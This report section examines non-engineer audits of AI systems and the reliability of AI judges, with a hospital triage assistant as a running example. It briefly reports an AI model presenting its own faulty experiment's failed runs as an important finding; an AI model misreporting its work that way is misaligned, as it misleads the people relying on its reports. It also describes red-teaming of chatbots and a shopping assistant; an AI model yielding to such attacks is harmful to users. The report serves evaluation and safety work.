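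*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collects 15 cases of users investigating harmful behaviour in areas such as image search, machine translation and credit scoring. The researchers chose widely varied cases with plenty of public evidence, and they say the set is not comprehensive. The cases prove that ordinary users sometimes find real faults, but they can't show how often, because the collection leaves out faults that no user noticed and probably also suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

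Twitter's users also had each other's help. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examines how people divide the work in such audits, where one user may suggest an explanation and others test it. A compliance officer working alone with a browser has to do both.

Some organisations have gathered crowds for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies, and got some of the chatbots to give instructions for illicit behaviour. The crowd included hackers and researchers as well as students, so the event is weak evidence about what people without technical skills can find.

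### IndieLabel

Perspective API scores how toxic a comment is, and publishers such as the *New York Times* use it to help moderate reader comments. Someone who suspects that it treats certain comments unfairly would normally have to rate thousands of them to prove it. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool, IndieLabel, that needs only about 20 ratings.

The user rates these 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic. IndieLabel then uses collaborative filtering to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. Film services use the same method to recommend what people with similar tastes have enjoyed. IndieLabel bases its predictions on the individual ratings, not the averages, from people who rated comments for the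 system's training data.

Suppose that a user's 20 ratings closely match those of one earlier rater, Ann, and differ from those of another, Bob. Ann gave some other comment a 4 for toxicity and Bob gave it a 1. IndieLabel would predict that the user would give it something close to 4. If Perspective treats that comment as harmless, the tool will show it to the user as a likely disagreement. (The real calculation draws on many raters at once.)

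Training the model that predicts the ratings takes about 30 seconds, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022). The user then chooses a topic, looks at a chart showing where Perspective agrees and disagrees with the predicted ratings, and selects examples for a report to the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen non-technical people looked for faults in Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity. They independently found the same sorts of problems that experts had already published. Earlier research had shown, for example, that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing racial or gender identity terms. The participants also raised problems that had received less attention, including that Perspective missed veiled hate speech and flagged slurs that the groups they once targeted now use about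 themselves.

That is a good result for half an hour's work, but Lam and colleagues compared the participants' findings with what experts had published. They did not give 17 engineers the same tool and the same half-hour. Engineers might have found the same neglected problems, or fewer.

IndieLabel also treats any disagreement with the user as a possible fault, and users don't always agree with each other. Some participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case. Treating disagreement as a possible fault is reasonable in comment moderation, because what counts as toxic depends partly on who reads it. It makes less sense for a question like whether a patient is having a stroke, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The hospital could use the method to find replies that patients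 consider confusing or cold, but it would first need many people's individual ratings of similar replies, which it probably doesn't have.

### WeAudit

A user's report is useful only if somebody at the company can act on it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes the trouble companies had recruiting user auditors, guiding them and using their reports. WeAudit, a web platform from 2025, was meant to help both users and practitioners, the people who build or test AI systems in industry. Its designers first consulted 11 users and 7 practitioners. They then had 45 users audit an image generator over three weeks, and interviewed 10 practitioners afterwards.

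WeAudit divides the work into six activities, and users can go back and forth between them. A user who suspected that the generator drew nearly all nurses as women would:

- **explore**, by trying different requests
- **inspect** the images for a pattern
- **reflect** on whether the pattern could harm anyone
- **report** the finding
- **discuss** it with other users
- **verify** other people's findings

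On WeAudit, most of the help came from other people. Users could study worked examples, see what others had tried and discuss what they had found. Park and colleagues report that users uncovered subtle failures that people would otherwise have overlooked, and that practitioners found the reports actionable. Four of the eight researchers had helped to create WeAudit. The researchers note that they evaluated the platform as a whole, so nobody knows whether the discussions, the worked examples or the three weeks of practice helped most.

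### HAAC

Park and colleagues' own system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), replaces some of that human help with AI. One AI agent suggests messages that might make the audited system fail. The auditor can send, edit or ignore them. The auditor reads the replies without help. When the conversation ends, a second agent, the Detector, flags possible failures, and a third drafts a report for the auditor to correct. A fourth groups the finished reports for the practitioners who have to act on them.

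In February 2026, 71 students on a course at a US university used HAAC to audit a shopping assistant that the researchers had built. The assistant's failures included making unsafe recommendations, inventing product details and ignoring a customer's budget. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the AI agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
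|---|---|---|
| Attempts to provoke a failure | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attempts | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled, but the benefit was uneven. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35, about half the class, had no success either way. Bad luck, rather than a lack of talent for auditing, could explain many of those failures, because students made only four or five attempts each with AI help. If every attempt had the same 16.5% chance of success (51 out of 310), about half of those who made four attempts would have failed every time.

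A bigger problem is that the students themselves judged whether the shopping assistant had failed. A language model extracted their verdicts from their notes and reports, but no independent expert checked those verdicts. The agents may have helped students find more failures, or may have led them to call more replies failures.

Some of the results fit the second explanation as well as the first. When students had the agents but wrote their own messages, they succeeded in 12.9% of attempts, compared with 4.4% without the agents. They may have learned from the suggestions, as several of them said, but the Detector also gave its opinion on the replies to these messages. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. This would separate the two effects.

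The students left much of the Detector's work unchanged. It flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students recorded the same category of failure in 264 of those cases (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They submitted 160 reports in sessions where the drafting agent was available, and 150 of these were the AI's drafts, unedited. One student said they hadn't spent much time thinking when the AI was helping, and felt more connected to the reports written without it.

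The success rate is hard to reconcile with these figures, which suggest that the students accepted the Detector's flags without scrutiny. If they had really accepted every flag, they would have counted 275 successes, not 51. So in at least 224 cases, the Detector reported a failure but the student recorded that the attempt had not succeeded. Perhaps the students left the Detector's label in place without believing it. If so, a manager who read only the labels would think the shopping assistant far worse than the students did.

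Of the 71 students, 33 sent only the suggested messages, 21 ignored them, and 17 mixed them with their own. In a later survey, 24 students said the suggestions had given them ideas they might not otherwise have had, which matters for beginners who don't know what to write. But six described being drawn into the AI's way of doing things. One began writing messages in a similar style after using a few of the AI's, and another wondered whether seeing examples so early had limited what came to mind.

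Of the 71 students, 38 tried more strategies with the agents than without them, 26 tried the same number and seven tried fewer. The class as a whole did not try more, because together the students had already tried every attack strategy on the researchers' list and covered every type of failure without AI help. The agents would therefore be most useful to someone auditing alone. In a large group, they might do harm if they led everyone to test the same things.

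Another reason to worry about narrowness is that the shopping assistant and all the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. That would score 0 for shared components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

### What practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. Each spent about an hour trying one or two attacks, reading some of the students' records and using a dashboard that summarised the rest.

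The practitioners wanted to know what the students had tested as well as what had gone wrong. Ten failures in 20 attempts is a much higher failure rate than ten in 2,000. One practitioner asked who the auditors were and what the broad label "safety" covered. Another immediately asked whether the fault lay in the model or in a missing filter, because the two would need different repairs.

They also wanted to be able to repeat an attack, so that if the developer said it had fixed a fault, they could send the same messages in the same order and see whether the system still failed. A description of the failure isn't enough for this. A patient's complaint that the triage assistant "didn't take my chest pain seriously" might be true and important, but the vendor would need the patient's exact words, the assistant's replies and the version number to reproduce the problem.

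The practitioners disagreed about which failures to deal with first. One started with the most common type and another with the most severe. A third would escalate privacy, fairness and policy problems however rare they were. The order depends on what each team is responsible for, so a dashboard can't determine it.

Finally, they wanted evidence about the auditing agents themselves, such as when somebody had last updated the attack strategies and why the AI had proposed a particular message. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said. If the hospital tested its assistant again next year and found fewer faults, it would have to check whether the assistant had improved or only the Detector had changed.

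### Do they find faults that engineers miss?

No published study seems to compare what engineers and non-engineers find when they are given the same audit task, tools and amount of time.

The HAAC study's participants are an odd choice for a study of non-engineers. Most had never done any red-teaming, but 46 of the 71 were studying computer science, AI, or software and systems engineering. Park and colleagues could have made a rough comparison between these 46 and the other 25 but did not, partly because everyone came from a single class. The results therefore apply to beginners at auditing, many of whom could presumably program.

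Ribeiro and Lundberg, in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, tested AdaTest, a tool in which a language model proposes test cases and a person steers it towards those that expose bugs. Expert users found about five times as many bugs per minute as they did with an older tool. People with no technical background found about ten times as many, but their baseline was a different and simpler tool. These figures measure how much each group improved, not which group found more bugs. If the experts went from four bugs to twenty in a given time, and the non-experts from one to ten, the non-experts would have gained more from AdaTest but still found only half as many bugs.

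Without a direct comparison, the Twitter case is probably the best evidence that users catch what engineers miss, because the company's own staff had looked for the same bias and not found it. But only a few employees had looked, while millions of users had months to notice the problem. The users may have succeeded because they knew what it was like to be cropped out of a photo, or simply because there were so many of them. If their knowledge made the difference, half a dozen well-chosen patients could be very useful to the hospital, but if their numbers did, it would need hundreds.

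IndieLabel gives some support to the first explanation, since 17 people, drawing on their own experience and that of their communities, were enough to raise neglected problems. The teachers in Hawai'i would probably also notice things an outsider wouldn't. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a ChatGPT answer saying that Captain Cook's visit "ended tragically" with his death. An engineer could check every sentence and find nothing false, but someone who knew the history would see that the answer leaves out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

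Many papers state the claim with more confidence than this evidence justifies. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), for instance, says that users often discover biases in image generators that expert auditors miss. But the papers tend to rely on the same earlier work. Park and colleagues trace the idea to the 15 hand-picked cases in *Everyday algorithm auditing*, and other researchers cite it for much the same point, but repeated citations of the same cases don't add new evidence.

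Knowing the subject may make people less alert to some faults. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied people using AI agents and found that domain experts noticed problems less often than general users. The researchers think the experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's output and trusted that the agent had worked properly. An emergency doctor might likewise see that the triage assistant's advice was sound but not notice that the assistant had taken the details from another patient's record.

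The users in that study were trying to get a job done, not looking for faults, so an expert asked to audit might well have been more careful. But being confident doesn't show that a person can find faults. About 75% of the users felt sure they could spot problems with AI, and those who had had bad experiences with it were just as overconfident.

### Can they certify a system?

None of these studies tested whether non-engineers can certify a system, and none measured how well compliance officers audit one. Park and colleagues' second study comes closest, since two of its four practitioners were compliance leads. But they test or assess AI systems for a living, and the researchers recorded what they wanted from the tool, not how many faults they found.

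Certifying is harder than finding faults because it depends on what the tester has missed, so a clean result can be misleading. According to the HAAC figures, 62 of the 71 students had no success in 12 minutes without AI help. They could honestly have reported finding nothing wrong, although nine classmates believed they had made the same assistant fail. With AI help, 39 could still have reported finding nothing.

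More testing helps, but as with the AI that prescribed acne creams, 100 cases without a mistake don't guarantee safety. A triage assistant that makes a dangerous mistake in 3% of typical cases would have about a 5% chance of passing a 100-case test, and in a department that sees 200 patients a day it would make about six such mistakes daily. Engineers face the same problem, but they can at least automate the test and run 10,000 cases, provided somebody has written down the right answers.

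Non-engineers may be better at judging which systems deserve the most scrutiny. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 members of the public to assess descriptions of 13 systems that help governments make decisions. Their risk ratings broadly matched the severity that experts had assigned. But participants who recognised that a system might be biased did not reliably make bias a priority for its design. They also worked only from written descriptions, after an introduction in which a fictional social worker showed them how to reason about such systems. People who can spot a worrying proposal may still be unable to tell whether the finished product works.

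Researchers could test certification directly by building several versions of a triage assistant, some with known dangerous faults and some without. Engineers, emergency doctors and compliance officers would each have a day to decide which versions a hospital could safely use. The results would show how often each group approved a dangerous version and how often it rejected a good one.

The hospital can try something similar on a small scale before it relies on its compliance officer. A doctor could add 20 dangerous replies to a batch of 200 and count how many the officer catches, first without the AI judge's verdicts and then, on a new batch, with them. If the officer catches 12 alone and 18 with the judge, the judge is helping. If the officer misses exactly the replies that the judge misses, the judge is in effect certifying the system in the officer's place.

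## Can a language model do the grading?

Most evaluation tools for people who do not program use an AI judge in place of an engineer's code or a doctor's reading. The hospital's compliance officer could search the triage assistant's replies for the word "ambulance", but could not read 5,000 of them and decide which were safe. With an AI judge, the officer depends less on the vendor's engineers but more on a model, often one from the company whose model is under audit. For example, the officer might pick an OpenAI model to judge an assistant that runs on another OpenAI model.

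### From rubric to score

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, shows how an AI judge works. Physicians wrote the rubrics. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion in a rubric describes one expectation and carries positive or negative points. The judge reads the conversation alongside one criterion at a time and decides whether the reply meets it. Software then adds up the points and divides the total by the maximum a reply could earn.

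Suppose the hospital's doctors write four criteria for a man with crushing chest pain, and the assistant's reply meets three of them:

| The reply tells him to | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| call an ambulance | 10 | Yes |
| avoid driving | 5 | No |
| unlock the front door | 3 | Yes |
| try an antacid first | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 5 of 18 points, or 0.28. If the judge overlooks the antacid, the score rises to 13 of 18, or 0.72, so a single misreading can make a dangerous reply look fairly good.

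AI judges are attractive because they are fast. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's method to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. The summaries had 41,180 criteria in total, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request. A doctor who spent a minute on each criterion would need about 17 working weeks.

An AI judge can assess several criteria at once. RAND, a US research organisation, compared five methods, including giving the judge a single rubric, splitting up the criteria, and having software improve the judge's instructions. It made the comparison because it considers existing AI judges biased, fragile and inconsistent with expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

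### Order, length and shared mistakes

When an AI judge compares two replies, it may favour one because of its position. Lucas and colleagues cite a measurement from 2023 that put this effect at 5 to 15 percentage points. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that newer judges still have the problem. Nine models from seven companies chose the better of two replies to each of 1,000 requests, and all nine favoured the reply labelled A, despite instructions to ignore the order. The hospital could show the judge each pair in both orders and discard any choice that changed. It could also avoid the problem by scoring each reply separately, as HealthBench does.

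AI judges also tend to reward long replies. Scoring replies separately doesn't prevent this, and a rubric may make it worse, because a reply that mentions everything will probably meet more of the criteria. But a frightened patient might stop reading a long reply before reaching the line about calling an ambulance.

The third known error is that a judge favors its own output, or output from its model family. This may be partly because models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When the judge and the model being graded had picked the same wrong answer, it was marked as right.

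Suppose the assistant's model gets 60 of 100 medical questions right, and the judge, which grades by comparing the model's answers with its own, would get 80 right. They give the same wrong answer to 12 questions, and the judge gets two wrong that the model got right. The judge will then award the model 60 + 12 − 2 = 70 marks, ten too many.

In some cases, the judges significantly overrated models from their own provider. This can happen even when a judge doesn't recognise its own style, so rewriting the replies in a neutral style wouldn't fully solve it. The same mechanism can make a judge underrate a better model, because the judge gives no credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A hospital that used an old, cheap judge might therefore underrate a new assistant.

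### Agreement with doctors

OpenAI published a large set of physicians' judgements with HealthBench so that people could check its grader. The set contains 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. Researchers usually report a judge's agreement with the physicians as a "macro-F1" score, which runs from 0 to 1. They first calculate an F1 score for the verdict "met":

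F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of cases that both the judge and the physician marked "met", FP the number that only the judge did, and FN the number that only the physician did. The final score is the average of this score and the one calculated the same way for "not met".

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that also uses macro-F1, explains that this measure is less sensitive than simple agreement to lopsided data. Suppose a doctor says that replies met 90 of 100 criteria, and a useless judge says "met" every time. They agree on 90% of the criteria, but the judge's F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.47.

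In 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, and got 0.698. The same researchers also compared each physician with the others who had judged the same case, and the physicians scored 0.672. By this measure, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own servers agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with one another. Running the model there would also solve the privacy problem of sending patients' messages to an outside judge.

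This is the best evidence in favour of AI judges, but it covers only 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, as were 85% of the 41,180 criteria in the AI Overviews study. The check on GPT-4.1 included none of these specific criteria. They could be easier to judge, since "tells him not to drive" is more concrete than a general criterion about good communication, but they may also require more medical knowledge.

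The physicians' 0.672 is also a fairly low standard. If half the criteria were met and the errors ran equally in both directions, that score would mean disagreement on about a third of the criteria. An average also doesn't show which criteria the judge got wrong. A judge that disagreed with doctors about politeness would be much safer than one that disagreed equally often about when to call an ambulance.

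Even a judge that agrees well with doctors may produce scores that aren't comparable with another judge's. *MeditronFO* had Gemma grade gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that OpenAI had already scored using GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.4 points lower on the general criteria. But on the full test and a harder subset of it, Gemma scored the model higher at its lowest reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported at its highest. Less reasoning shouldn't make the replies better, so the researchers attributed the difference to the grader. They couldn't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number, because Gemma scored higher on some types of criteria and lower on others. If the hospital changes its judge next year, it should regrade this year's replies with the new judge before deciding that the assistant has improved.

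The hospital could base its own check on the one in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Three chief physicians in China, who had not helped to write the rubrics, judged replies to 159 items covering 53 diseases and conditions without seeing each other's judgements or the AI grader's. The researchers compared each physician's judgements with those of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. This gave the researchers a human standard to compare the AI grader against.

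The pass mark was lenient, however. The grader could pass by matching the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, and with only three physicians, it could do so while scoring below two of them. It could also pass if the margin of error around its score included the physicians' average, which is more likely with a small sample because the margin is wider. A hospital should set a stricter rule for criteria where a mistake could kill somebody.

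### Criteria that change during grading

All these checks treat the rubric as settled, but people often change their minds about what they want once they start reading replies. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after studying nine practitioners who used a tool for building AI judges. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had.

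The hospital's doctors might begin with the criterion "tells the patient to call an ambulance". After reading thirty replies, they come across "call an ambulance if the pain gets worse", and it's unclear whether that meets the criterion. Most may decide that it should fail and rewrite the criterion, because the man needs an ambulance now. A doctor grading by hand would probably have stopped to ask. An AI judge has to answer "met" or "not met", and might pass the same bad advice in hundreds of replies.

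Criteria drift is therefore a bigger problem when a model does the grading. It also conflicts with advice from IMDA, the Singapore agency, to set the pass mark before testing. A vendor could easily describe a convenient change to the rubric as something it had learned from the replies.

The hospital can deal with both problems by splitting its cases. The doctors would revise the rubric while reading a first batch, then stop changing it and have the judge score a second batch that nobody had seen. They would keep the old versions and record the reason for each change. If they later found a serious gap, they could revise the rubric again, but they would have to regrade everything. An AI judge makes this easier because it can regrade 5,000 replies overnight, whereas doctors would be tempted to leave the early marks alone.

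### What Epoch AI found by grading by hand

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task. The score was the share of rubric items the work met, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

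In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. A company that chose between them by the index alone would have missed a large difference in how well they do Epoch's work.

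The two comparisons differed in their tasks as well as their grading. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's set of tasks is also small, so a few lucky attempts could account for some of the 17 points. The result is a good reason not to rely on automatically graded tests alone, but it doesn't measure how often AI judges are wrong.

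Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If an AI judge has the same preference, a hospital that uses it to compare the assistant's advice with a nurse's may conclude that the assistant's advice is better when it is worse.

An example from October suggests the kind of mistake a judge might overlook. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The write-up might well have met a criterion such as "reports a clear finding and supports it with data", so somebody had to notice that the experiment was faulty.

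### How many judges a panel is worth

One way to correct an AI judge's mistakes is to use several judges and take a vote. This works well only when the judges make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote the one that is wrong.

Statisticians have a formula for this, which they developed for surveys. Suppose each judge's errors have variance *v*, a measure of how widely they scatter. If *n* judges err independently, the variance of their average is *v*/*n*. If the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, it is larger:

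(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. However many judges the hospital adds, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

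| Correlation of errors | Three judges | Nine judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Correlation matters even more when the hospital wants to catch every dangerous reply. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for how often two reviewers both miss a fault. If each misses a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, they both miss a share *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). If two judges each miss 10% of 1,000 dangerous replies, independent judges would both miss 10, but judges with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 55.

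The correlation of 0.44 comes from the test in which Kohli's nine judges chose between two replies. In the main experiment, the same models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On two other sets of sentences, the equivalents were 2.35 and 2.48.

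The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli calculated that nine equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on the other two sets the best judge beat the panel. But the hospital would need a set of correct answers to find out which judge was best.

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.46, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

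People also make the same mistakes as one another, though less often in this experiment. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an older experiment with 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, probably because some inputs were hard for every programmer.

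Kohli's figures come from sentence puzzles, not medical advice, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so a judge could be marked wrong for siding with a minority of the people. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 when Kohli looked only at pairs on which at least 80% of the people agreed.

### Checking the judge

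LLM-FACETS and similar tools can put judges from several model families on a panel, which is still a good idea for the hospital. Using a judge from a different company reduces the commercial conflict of interest and the risk that a judge will favour its own family. It also improves the audit's score for shared components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. But mixing families does little to reduce shared mistakes. In Kohli's experiment, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 judges, less than the full panel of nine was worth. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

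A panel may be more useful for deciding what people should read. Kohli's judges disagreed about 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and the panel made about 90% of its mistakes on those pairs. The sample included many difficult pairs by design, so a hospital might see fewer disagreements. Doctors who read only those disagreements would still have a lot to read, and they would miss any dangerous reply that the whole panel had passed.

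Publishing the judges' reasoning lets other people challenge particular marks. A doctor who reads that a reply passed because it "mentions an ambulance" can object that the reply suggested calling one only if the pain got worse. However, few people will read 5,000 explanations, and a compliance officer may accept a wrong mark because its explanation is fluent. The explanation may also leave out what influenced the judge. Transluce, for example, found that models' behaviour shifted with the user's identity even when their reasoning didn't mention it.

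The strongest defence is to have doctors grade a random sample without seeing the judge's marks, because people who see an AI's verdict first may accept it, as many of the HAAC students seem to have done. Suppose the judge passes 4,800 of 5,000 replies. If doctors read a random 200 of the passed replies and find four dangerous ones, the hospital can estimate that about 96 of the 4,800 are dangerous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends a separate check for every combination of judge and audited model, so the hospital would have to repeat the check after changing either.

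The need to hand-grade a sample also limits how much work the judge can save. In 2025, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can more than halve the hand-graded data needed, as Kohli reports. If the doctors would need to grade 1,000 replies for a precise enough result without a judge, they would still need to grade at least 500 with such a judge.

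A random sample can still miss rare mistakes, so the doctors should also read every reply that told a patient with chest pain, slurred speech or sudden weakness to stay at home, whatever mark the judge gave it.
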